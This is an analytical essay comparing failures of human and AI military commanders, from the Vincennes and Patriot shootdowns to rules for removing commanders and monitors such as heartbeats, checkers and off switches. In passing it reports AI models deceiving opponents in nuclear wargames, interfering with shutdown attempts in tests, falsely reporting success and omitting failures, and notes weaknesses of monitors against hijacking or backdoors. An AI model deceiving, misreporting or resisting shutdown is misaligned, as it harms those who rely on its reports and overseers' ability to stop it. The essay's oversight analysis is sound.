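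Heavy drinking also occurs among senior officers. In 2013 the US Air Force removed Major General Michael Carey, who commanded its land-based nuclear missiles, after he drank heavily on an official trip to Moscow. Illness usually disables one officer at a time, but an infectious disease can disable many at once. In 2020 more than a quarter of the crew of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt tested positive for the coronavirus, and the ship spent nearly two months in Guam.

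Some machines perform worse the longer they run, even though they don't get tired. In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been on for about 100 hours. A tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for an incoming Iraqi missile in the wrong place. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. A restart takes less time than a tired officer needs to rest, but someone has to know that it is necessary.

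### How the crew of the Vincennes misread a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, recorded what the sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, with comments from two superiors.

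The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. A sailor queried the aircraft electronically and received a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military plane on the ground. The sailor had selected the airliner on his screen, but the query area did not move with it, and he left that area over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room disputed the identification.

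| | What Aegis recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, in the last half-minute before he decided |
| Identification code | One that civilian and military aircraft both use | One linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles off centre | Leaving its route for an attack position |

The false altitude reports came from a petty officer whose own display showed the aircraft climbing. He was convinced it was attacking, and by the end he was shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the reports without looking. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them". The captain, Will Rogers, had held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and he had less than a minute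 to make the final decision.

After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty drew on their advice to suggest that the petty officer had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which the two experts called "scenario fulfillment". Alternatively, the petty officer may have read out the distance, which really was falling, and the others may have mistaken it for the altitude.

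Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have decided whether Rogers fired, because an aircraft at that height could still attack and Rogers was out of time. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

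Software would almost certainly have reported the altitude correctly, but it might still have fired. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. A simple program could easily classify an unidentified aircraft as a threat if it left a military airfield, flew straight at a ship in combat and ignored repeated warnings. The Vincennes case is therefore strong evidence that people misread good data under stress, but weaker evidence that an automated ship would have spared the airliner. The equipment also made the mistakes easier to make. Fogarty recommended letting the queried area follow the selected aircraft and showing altitude on the large screens that the captain used.

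The error persisted long after the moment of stress. The ship reported a descending aircraft to its headquarters, and Crowe's first public account was also wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual corridor. People at several levels of the chain had passed on a false report, which was corrected only by using the tapes.

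### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies an object as an aircraft or a missile based on its flight path and other signs. The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

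On 22 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado bomber that was coming in to land. The battery's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The software's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's automatic identification system, which should have answered the battery's query, had a fault that the aircraft's crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the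 battery's crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor struck the aircraft, killing the pilot.

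The official reviews divided the blame in different ways:

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and sensors | Criteria for a missile too broad | False track from radar interference |
| Other equipment | Faulty identification system, missing codes, poor communications | – |
| Crew | Followed the rules, with no negligence | Director failed to stop the engagement |
| Training and procedures | Taught to react fast and trust the system | Taught to react fast and trust the system |

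US Central Command concluded that the first crew had fired in good faith, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the second case, an investigation traced the loss of the F/A-18 to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, thought the reprimand was unfair. He believed that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and that the board was judging the director with hindsight.

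The Army's own records support him. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and training did not cover it, so crews practised fixed drills instead of learning when to doubt the system. Responsibility for the 2003 failures therefore also lies with the people who knew about the flaw and neither fully fixed it nor prepared crews for it.

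The reviewers also disagreed about the remedy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, wanted operators to have more control. Hawley supported this in 2007, but by 2017 he doubted that people could reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system, because they have to stay alert through uneventful hours and then understand a new situation within seconds. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot batteries to get its permission before firing. This protected aircraft but in practice took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile can arrive before anyone gives permission.

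Equipment and people failed together again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. A second missile missed another F/A-18 by one or two plane lengths. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty didn't know it was down. The Navy found related software faults across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million on corrections. Investigators still held the captain responsible, because he could have learned about the faults and allowed for them.

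Blaming the last person who could have stopped a shot may be a fair way to run a navy, but it distorts the statistics. If investigators do this, they will record many failures by both people and machines as human error, and the machines will look more reliable than they are.

### The false alarms at NORAD

People also catch machines' errors. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. GAO later reported that someone had accidentally fed test data into the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's computers produced another false warning of an attack. Bomber crews and command posts began their routine preparations, and in Washington the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* explains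 that officers called off the alert because the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack showed nothing unusual.

The suspected cause was a failed 46-cent computer chip. GAO (1985) also blamed lax test procedures. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that nearly the same false warning recurred on 6 June and that officers stopped it at a lower level, though some bomber crews had already started their engines.

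The officers at NORAD checked the computers against other information, while the adviser on the Vincennes failed to use the correct altitude in front of him. NORAD's officers were also not under fire, which must have made it easier to doubt what the screen showed.

None of the four known false alarms between November 1979 and June 1980, including one in May 1980 whose details are still secret, led to war. But four cases are too few to show that people reliably catch such errors, since they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in two. Software could also make the comparison that the officers used to catch the error, by refusing to raise an alarm unless the sensors confirmed it. Its designers would have to think of this check beforehand, whereas the officers could work it out during the alarm.

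### Language models in an unfamiliar crisis

Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it handled ordinary situations well and ambiguous ones badly. Language models are more flexible because they can reason about events that no programmer listed. It is less clear whether they reason well about such events, and war produces many situations that rarely appear in training data.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that the models deceived their opponents without being told to and never chose to give way or withdraw. Crises escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible, although deterrence theory predicts the opposite. The models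 used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, mostly on the battlefield, and rarely launched all-out attacks on the other country.

According to a criticism of such studies that AI Frontiers published in June, no leader would hand over the most important decision of his life to a machine, or follow its advice against his own judgement. US law also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and models have no real nuclear wars to learn from. These are good reasons not to read the 95% as a forecast of nuclear war, but they are less reassuring about conventional forces. Armies are more willing to automate those, and a model that never backs down could turn a border incident into a battle.

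The study has a bigger gap as a comparison of machines with officers, because Payne did not have human teams play the same games. The results therefore cannot support the *New York Post* headline that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. People also behave more recklessly in a game than they would with real cities at stake, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction too. Developers have since replaced all three models. The study still gives a reason to test command systems on crises in which the right decision is to retreat, and to give officers the same test.

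### When a system leaves out what went wrong

A commander depends on reports from below, so a subordinate who hides a failure can do as much harm as one who fails. An AI system can falsely report success, as Claude did in 2025 when it gave hackers stolen passwords that did not work. It can also mislead by leaving something out.

Suppose a group commander asks an AI system whether the two fords in the northern sector are clear. The system has images of one ford, but the file for the other is missing. If it answers that it found no enemy at the fords, the answer is true, but the commander may leave the second ford unguarded. In an office, someone would probably notice the missing file the next day, but in battle it might go unnoticed until enemy tanks have crossed the river.

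Officers also leave things out, and they have stronger motives than a model to hide bad news, which can end a career. A model's omissions should be easier to reduce, because a force can change the model's instructions in an afternoon and require it to list in every report what it could not check. The force would still have to compare some reports with the logs, because the model might omit an obstacle from both the summary and the list.

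### AI's part in the Minab strike

The strike on the school in Minab is the case people most often cite as a deadly AI error. It is established that many of the dead were children and that, during the campaign, US forces were using Maven, which included Claude.

It is not established that an AI system chose the school. Küsters and Conradie write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude identified it as a target. They cite a Substack post and a *Guardian* article, but the article's headline, "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing", does not seem to support their claim. An AI system could have misread an image or ranked the building too high. An old database entry could also have put the school on the list, or an officer could have chosen it without software. Each of these errors would need a different correction.

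The public also doesn't know how long the person who approved the strike reviewed it, or what the screen showed. An assessor should therefore leave Minab out of any error rate for AI until investigators publish how the target got onto the list, but still count it as a severe error by the whole command chain, people and software together.

### Comparing error rates fairly

Patriot's error rate varies greatly with what its mistakes are counted against. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American batteries, of which two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions during the same weeks, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 missions. Both rates are correct, but the 18% depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes,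 the rate would have been about 2% with the same software and crews.

Neither figure shows whether people would have done better, because no human crews defended the same area without Patriot's software. People made similar mistakes in that war. In a third incident that the Defense Science Board describes, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. A fair comparison would give officers and machines the same task, information and time to decide.

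The estimate also has to count failures to act, because a system that never fired would cause no friendly-fire incidents but would not stop real attacks. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors. Fogarty listed the Stark among the things on Captain Rogers's mind fourteen months later.

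The closest thing to a fair test of AI command work is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, which began in 2025. Human staffs and AI tools are given the same battle-management problems, such as which aircraft to send against which target, and experts judge whether the resulting plans would work. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude described an early trial in which the software produced far more options in seconds than the human staff did in about 15 minutes, but not all of the software's options were viable.

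The machines did much better in DASH 3. The Air Force reported that the AI systems made recommendations up to 90% faster than people and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable. Human staffs took about 19 minutes to make their recommendations, and only 48% of their plans were viable.

The difference is large and would be hard to explain away entirely, but the Air Force compared the best of several machines with human staffs in general. If the staffs varied as much as people usually do, the best of them probably scored well above 48%. The Air Force also wants the technology to succeed. The share of viable plans does not measure how bad the others were, and a plan that sends an aircraft with too little fuel to return is much worse than one that wastes a missile. The next experiment would be more informative if the Air Force published every team's results and graded each failed plan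 by the harm it would have caused.

Pressure is harder to reproduce. The staffs in DASH were not under fire, so they had an advantage over the crew of the Vincennes. The machines also had an advantage, because their data links worked and their developers had expected the kind of problems they faced. A harder test would keep the staffs awake for a night and cut off half the machines' data.

The same problem affects estimates from real wars. Küsters and Conradie quote Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, who estimates that only around 90% of the targets AI systems identified in Gaza were legitimate. At 1,000 targets a day, about 100 would be wrong. That number is alarming in itself, but to judge whether the software made things worse, we would also need the human error rate on the same kind of target and the number of strikes human analysts could have proposed in a day.

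### Would armed forces adopt only systems that err less?

In the discussion under his essay, Bogosian, who sees nothing uniquely wrong with AI weapons, argues that this problem will largely solve itself because the military would probably not want machines that made serious errors much more often than people. A commenter replies that automated weapons could greatly reduce small errors while making a very large one more likely. He cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped to push the US stock market down by almost a tenth within minutes. The market recovered within the hour, but countries would not recover from a war that quickly.

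Both can be right about the number of errors and still disagree about the harm. Suppose officers and an AI system each issue 10,000 orders. A minor error puts one crew under wrong orders for an hour, or one unit-hour. A severe error by the AI system does more harm than one by an officer, because it can affect every unit that uses the same software. These numbers are illustrative:

| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Unit-hours per severe error | Total unit-hours |
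|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| AI system | 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,100 |

The AI system makes 80% fewer errors than the officers and half as many severe ones, but does twice as much harm. It would do less harm than they do only if its severe error caused the loss of fewer than 2,400 unit-hours.

In a trial of 1,000 orders, an army would see about 10 minor errors from the machine and 50 from the officers, and there is a 90% chance that it would see no severe error from the machine. To be 95% confident that severe errors happen less than once in 10,000 orders, the army would need about 30,000 orders in a row without one. Software can process that many in simulation, though a human staff could not. But a simulation includes only the surprises its designers put in, and they could easily leave out the radar interference that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

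Patriot's history also counts against Bogosian's claim. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and the Army's own tests later showed the misclassifications. The Army used the mode anyway because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. Armed forces often accept a system with a known flaw if the alternative is no defence. They may be right to do so, but their adoption of a system is then poor evidence that it errs less than people do.

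Bogosian has a stronger argument when he replies that people also behave unpredictably in battle. The commenter thinks that human common sense makes the difference and wants a person to approve every decision to kill. Bogosian asks whether that means someone has to approve each shot or can give a general order to fire, as commanders do now. The F/A-18 was lost because of this kind of ambiguity, when a person gave the order that released the missile but thought he was only telling the crews to get ready.

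## Noticing that a commander has failed and removing it

To remove a failed commander, someone has to notice the failure, someone with the authority has to declare it, and the units have to stop obeying. Any of these steps can take too long. A crew may see within minutes that its captain is confused but have nobody to tell. If the commander is an AI program, an engineer may have a switch that stops it instantly and no reason to think he should use it.

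### The rules for removing people

When a commander has to be removed, a superior usually does it. Under Army Regulation 600-20, a senior US Army officer who loses confidence in a subordinate commander can suspend him immediately, but final relief needs a general's written approval. If a commander dies, becomes disabled or is absent, command passes, at least temporarily, to the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit. This works well when the commander is unconscious, but it is harder to apply when he is still giving orders and insists that he is fit, because his juniors must first establish that he is disabled.

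The Navy has a written rule for that situation. Article 1088, in the U.S. Navy's *Precedence, Authority and Command*, lets a subordinate relieve a commanding officer in "most unusual and extraordinary circumstances" by arresting him or putting him on the sick list. The subordinate needs approval from the Navy's personnel chief or the senior officer present, unless delay or some other obvious reason makes that impracticable. An officer who acts without approval must:

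- be next in line for command;
- be unable to refer the matter to a common superior;
- be certain that the captain is not following instructions the subordinate doesn't know about;
- have thought carefully and investigated as exhaustively as practicable;
- be convinced that a reasonable, prudent and experienced officer would consider the relief necessary.

It must also be obvious that leaving the captain in command would "seriously and irretrievably" harm the public interest. Everyone who advised relieving the captain shares responsibility for the decision. The condition about unknown instructions is especially hard to meet, because captains often have orders that their crews never see. The article could help against a captain who had behaved irrationally for a week, but it would have been useless in the last minute before the Vincennes fired.

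Superiors act much more often. By press counts, the US Navy relieved roughly 20 commanding officers a year in the early 2010s, out of about 1,500, or a little over 1%. That is similar to the 0.02 failures a year assumed for the example force, but it leaves out captains whose failures nobody noticed. The Navy also gives little detail about its reasons. In February 2026 a rear admiral relieved Captain Chavius Lewis of the destroyer USS Mason over a "loss of confidence" in his ability to command, which *USS Mason Commander Relieved* (2026) describes as a standard phrase. It can cover a near-collision or private misconduct, so outsiders can't tell how many of the relieved officers had given bad orders.

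A president has no superior to relieve him. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, which nobody has ever used, lets the vice president act with a majority of the heads of the executive departments, at present eight of fifteen, to relieve him. Congress can name another body to act in place of the department heads. The vice president becomes acting president as soon as he and the majority declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president cannot do his job. If the president replies in writing that he is able, he gets his powers back unless the same group objects within four days. If they object, Congress has about three weeks to decide, and only a two-thirds vote in both houses keeps him out of power.

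The Twenty-Fifth Amendment makes it quick to suspend a president but difficult to keep him out of office. The slow part of a suspension is probably getting eight department heads to agree, since the president chose them and can dismiss any who start to question his fitness.

### Lloyd Austin's hospital stay in January 2024

On 1 January 2024 the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, went to hospital with complications from cancer surgery. He was the link between the president and the commanders of US forces around the world, and some of his duties, including those for missile defence and nuclear weapons, required secure communications at all times. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, interviewed 44 witnesses and reconstructed what happened:

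| Time | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, 7:05 pm | Austin, in severe pain, phones his security officer, who calls an ambulance | His security team and, overnight, a junior military assistant |
| 2 January, 1:54 pm | The security officer reports that Austin has moved to intensive care | The junior military assistant |
| 2 January, 2:22 pm | Some of Austin's duties pass to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks | Hicks, who does not learn that he is in hospital |
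| 2 January, about 2:30 pm | Austin's senior military assistant phones other leaders | Austin's chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 4 January, 1:56 pm | The chief of staff passes on the news | Hicks and, that afternoon, the White House |
| 5 January | The Pentagon issues a press release, and Austin resumes his duties at 7 pm | The public |

The people around Austin saw that he was ill but did not pass the news on. His security officer testified that Austin told him, "We're not notifying anybody". Austin denied giving such an instruction, but the inspector general found the officer's account better supported. That evening the staff sent an email containing the hospital's code word and recalled it 27 minutes later. Doctors gave Austin's aides few details because of medical privacy law. Some aides also assumed the White House knew, because they had heard that its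 medical unit did. By 3 January the chief of staff, Kelly Magsamen, was texting colleagues that Austin "can't just go totally dark on his staff".

It is unclear who declared Austin unable to serve. The junior assistant consulted a doctor, who recommended transferring Austin's duties because he probably couldn't give a military emergency his full attention. Lieutenant General Ronald Clark, the senior military assistant, first told investigators that he had made the decision. In a second interview he called it "a trigger" rather than a decision, because the staff couldn't get secure communications to Austin in intensive care and so his duties had to be transferred.

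When a defense secretary cannot do his job, federal law automatically makes the deputy the acting secretary, with all the secretary's powers. Hicks, the deputy, didn't realize that she had become acting secretary.

The practical handover went well. Hicks was on holiday in Puerto Rico with a full set of secure equipment, and she dealt with one request within five minutes of receiving it. But Austin's aides had told her staff only of a "medical situation", so for nearly 48 hours she did not know why she had taken over and could not judge whether she would be in charge for a day or a month, or what the president needed to hear. General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman, said that Clark had told him about the intensive care but not about the transfer of authority, which would mean he did not know who had taken over.

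Austin's duties were transferred within half an hour once his aides knew that secure communications couldn't reach him. They were much slower to respond to possible effects on his judgement. On the morning of 2 January he received several medicines that can affect thinking while he still held all his authority. He resumed his duties on 5 January without consulting his doctors, because he felt "able to function". On 6 and 8 January he had procedures under moderate sedation, with advice to avoid anything requiring an unimpaired mind for 24 hours. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone considered transferring his duties again.

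The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions* (2025) concluded that the secrecy had not harmed operations but had unnecessarily increased the risk. ABC News' *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House* reports that an earlier internal review had found "no indication of ill intent". That is plausible, since aides who respect a sick man's privacy can unintentionally leave a gap in the chain of command, but Austin's own subordinates carried out that review.

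In May 2024 the Pentagon issued a directive on such transfers. The inspector general considered it an improvement but wanted clearer definitions, a role for doctors and objective triggers, such as an emergency call or an ambulance ride. With an ambulance trigger, the staff would have had to consider a transfer about 19 hours before it happened. Austin accepted all 20 of the inspector general's recommendations shortly before leaving office.

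### Schlesinger's precautions in August 1974

Officials may once have limited a president's authority without a formal declaration. In the days before Richard Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, some of his colleagues worried about his drinking and state of mind. According to press reports later that month and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's own later accounts, Schlesinger wanted military leaders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Accounts differ on whether he gave an instruction or only watched for irregular orders, and no written instruction has been found.

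If the stronger version is true, Schlesinger noticed a possible failure, told a handful of people and took away part of President Nixon's power without his knowledge. He could do this quickly and reverse it easily, and it could have prevented a disaster. But no law gave him the right to do it, and nobody could check whether he was correct about Nixon. A defense secretary planning a coup could take the same step and give the same reason. The precaution would also have worked only if officers obeyed Schlesinger over Nixon, which was never tested.

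Episodes like this make the human command chain hard to assess. Officers may be better at containing an unfit superior than the formal rules suggest, but they do it outside the law and leave few records.

### How a machine reveals a crash

Other software can check an AI command system every second. In the simplest arrangement, the system regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is still running. If it sends one every second and the monitoring software declares a failure after three are missing, the software detects a crash in about three seconds.

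Waiting for more missed heartbeats makes the monitor slower but reduces false alarms. Suppose a commander sends one heartbeat a second over a radio link that loses 1% of them at random. If the monitor removes the commander after three misses in a row, it will remove a working one about once every 12 days. Waiting for five takes two seconds longer and reduces this to about once in 320 years. But if an enemy jams the link so that half the heartbeats are lost, five in a row will go missing about once a minute. A monitor can't distinguish a jammed commander from a dead one, and a headquarters that has lost radio contact with an officer has the same problem.

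A watchdog timer does a similar job inside the machine. It is a countdown, usually in separate hardware, that the program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown runs out and the computer restarts. In 1997 a scheduling fault on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander repeatedly blocked an important task. Each time, a watchdog restarted the computer, which kept the lander usable until engineers on Earth corrected the program.

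Heartbeats and watchdogs show only that a program is running. The Patriot battery at Dhahran could have sent normal heartbeats throughout, despite its clock error. A hijacked system will also keep sending them, since the attacker wants it to seem healthy. Radio checks on human officers have the same weakness. They can detect that an officer has died, but a bribed or drunk officer may still answer promptly.

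### Why a plausible wrong order takes longer to catch

Catching a wrong order requires judging its content. One method is to give a second system the same reports and compare the results. This works well for questions with one right answer, such as the time or the position of a missile. An accurate second clock would have revealed the Patriot's timing error long before the attack.

There is rarely only one right order to give. Asked to defend the northern sector, one competent commander might put four teams at the bridge and another might put three. If every such difference raised an alarm, alarms would be constant. The second system therefore has to look for clearly unreasonable orders, and it will miss some of those and flag some good ones.

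Suppose an AI command system issues 10,000 orders a day, of which 10 are wrong, and a second system, the checker, flags 90% of the wrong orders and 1% of the sound ones. The checker will catch 9 wrong orders but also flag about 100 sound ones, so about 8% of its alerts are real. An officer who spends five minutes on each of the 109 alerts will need about nine hours. These numbers are illustrative, but almost any checker will produce mostly false alarms when wrong orders are rare. If the checker runs the same model as the commander, it will probably also miss the errors that both make.

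A wrong order that passes this check may go unnoticed until a crew reports something that contradicts it. If the software has sent the bridge teams to an empty road, the first such report may come only when enemy vehicles reach the bridge.

Every hour, the force can mix practice problems with known answers into an AI command system's real work, and take the system out of service if its score falls. Human officers would not tolerate being tested this way. The check should catch a bad update or corrupted data quickly, but it would not catch a dormant backdoor.

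### Who may switch a machine off

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating their functions. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask its operator before continuing. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the off switch should work from outside the model.

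These requirements help most when the bad behaviour is easy to see. An operator can notice when a drone leaves its area, but may see nothing wrong with an order that sends four teams to the wrong road.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only plans and gives orders may not be covered, even if every drone it directs is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would probably bring command software under the same rules.

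The January 2023 text is the latest version of the directive that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported concern in Congress about the revision and noted that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules to particular weapons.

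The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. On that definition, an AI command system has no authority of its own and only exercises a person's. Nobody has to prove it at fault, hold a hearing or get a general's signature before switching it off. This is an advantage over a human commander, because an operator can act on mild suspicion without ruining a career or risking a charge of mutiny.

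The same memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The fear that a company could do this is at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The requirement protects the force from its suppliers, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw through its other customers can only warn the Pentagon. Someone inside the force needs the authority to act on that warning at any hour.

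### Staff who defer to the machine

An off switch is useful only if its operators are willing to doubt the machine. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as systems become more autonomous and seem more reliable, operators defer to them and passive monitoring is no longer enough. They want compulsory human checks when a decision passes certain escalation thresholds, and logs that others can audit. Kane and Chaudhry add that language models present recommendations fluently, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, which may make the recommendations seem more trustworthy than they are.

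Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. They don't make clear whether the range covers all recommendations or only the wrong ones, and a laboratory task may differ greatly from work in a headquarters. If reviewers accept 70% of wrong orders and each review is independent, there is a 17% chance that five wrong orders in a row get through. The real chance is probably higher, because an officer who trusts the machine on one order tends to trust it on the next.

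The more reliable a machine is, the harder it is for the officer reviewing its orders to stay alert. If one order in 1,000 is wrong and he reviews 50 a day, he will see a wrong one about every three weeks. In between, he approves almost a thousand good orders, and each one makes checking seem more like a waste of time.

People also defer to other people, as the air-defence adviser did on the Vincennes and as Austin's security officers did when they stayed outside his hospital room because he wanted privacy. Rank, which a program doesn't have, makes it even harder to challenge a human commander.

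A force can measure how much its staff defer to an AI commander. Airport security agencies insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly plant wrong orders among the real ones and block the planted orders from reaching any unit. If officers catch only three out of ten, their approval is a weak safeguard, and the force should expect to take longer to remove a failed commander.

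Staff can also trust a machine too little. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Officers who quietly ignore an AI command system have informally removed it, much as Schlesinger may have done with Nixon. They may avoid carrying out some bad orders, but headquarters will still believe the units are following the system's plan.

### Forces that cannot fight without the machine

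Switching off a program takes a second, but replacing its work may take months. In the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, about 20 people using AI tools matched the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Without those tools, if each person worked as fast as a member of the old cell, they could do about 1% of its work. A commander who suspected the software would have to choose between doubtful targets and very few targets, and might well leave it running.

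The Pentagon has still not finished removing Claude from its systems more than six months after the president ordered it, which gives some idea of how long replacing an AI system can take. An emergency replacement might go faster, since the Pentagon's change was planned and covered peacetime offices as well as war rooms, but probably not within the hours a battle allows.

Armies have also depended too much on individual generals, but a general's deputy has usually attended the same meetings and read the same reports, and can do at least a passable version of the job. A staff that has never planned without software would be unable to take over the software's work even passably. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat therefore recommend keeping an "analogue fallback". To test this, a force would have to switch the system off without warning during exercises and count how many orders the staff still issue.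 Keeping enough trained people for the fallback would use up some of the savings that made the software attractive.

### Removing a sound commander by mistake

Every removal rule will sometimes remove a commander who was doing well. How sure someone should be before acting depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that the commander has failed, *H* the harm from leaving a failed commander in place and *C* the cost of removing a sound one, removal does less expected harm when

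*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a failed group commander would misdirect 100 crews for another ten hours, so *H* is 1,000 unit-hours. The cost of a mistaken removal depends mostly on how long the crews lack proper direction:

| Illustrative case | Cost of a mistaken removal (unit-hours) | Remove if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Officer whose deputy takes over in an hour | 100 | 9% |
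| AI system whose tested backup takes over in a minute | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| AI system whose work the staff need 20 hours to replace | 2,000 | 67% |

The same software can therefore be the easiest or the hardest commander to remove, depending on what the force has prepared. *H* is also larger if the next order would do irreversible harm, such as a strike on a city, and then even slight suspicion is enough to justify removing the commander.

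The Navy's article requires much more than 9% certainty. If "thoroughly convinced" means 95% sure, the standard makes sense only if a mistaken removal is 19 times as harmful as leaving a failed captain in place. That ratio is too high for one ship on one day, but the Navy also has to consider the effect on every other ship. If juniors could remove captains on a one-in-ten suspicion, no captain could rely on being obeyed in battle. Switching off one copy of a program doesn't encourage the others to mutiny, so a force can reasonably set a lower standard for machines.

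Setting a very low standard for removal is also dangerous. An operator who acts on a 0.2% suspicion will be wrong about 499 times in 500, and each handover is another chance for something to go wrong. An enemy can also trigger removals deliberately. One who has hijacked the backup can put it in command just by jamming the main system's heartbeats.

People have used false claims of incapacity in the same way. In August 1991, plotters in Moscow held Mikhail Gorbachev, who was well, at his holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was too ill to govern and that the vice president had taken over. Rules that require several people to agree, like those of the 25th Amendment, make this harder. A machine system can similarly require two independent signs of failure, such as missing heartbeat signals and a report from a crew, before switching to the backup.

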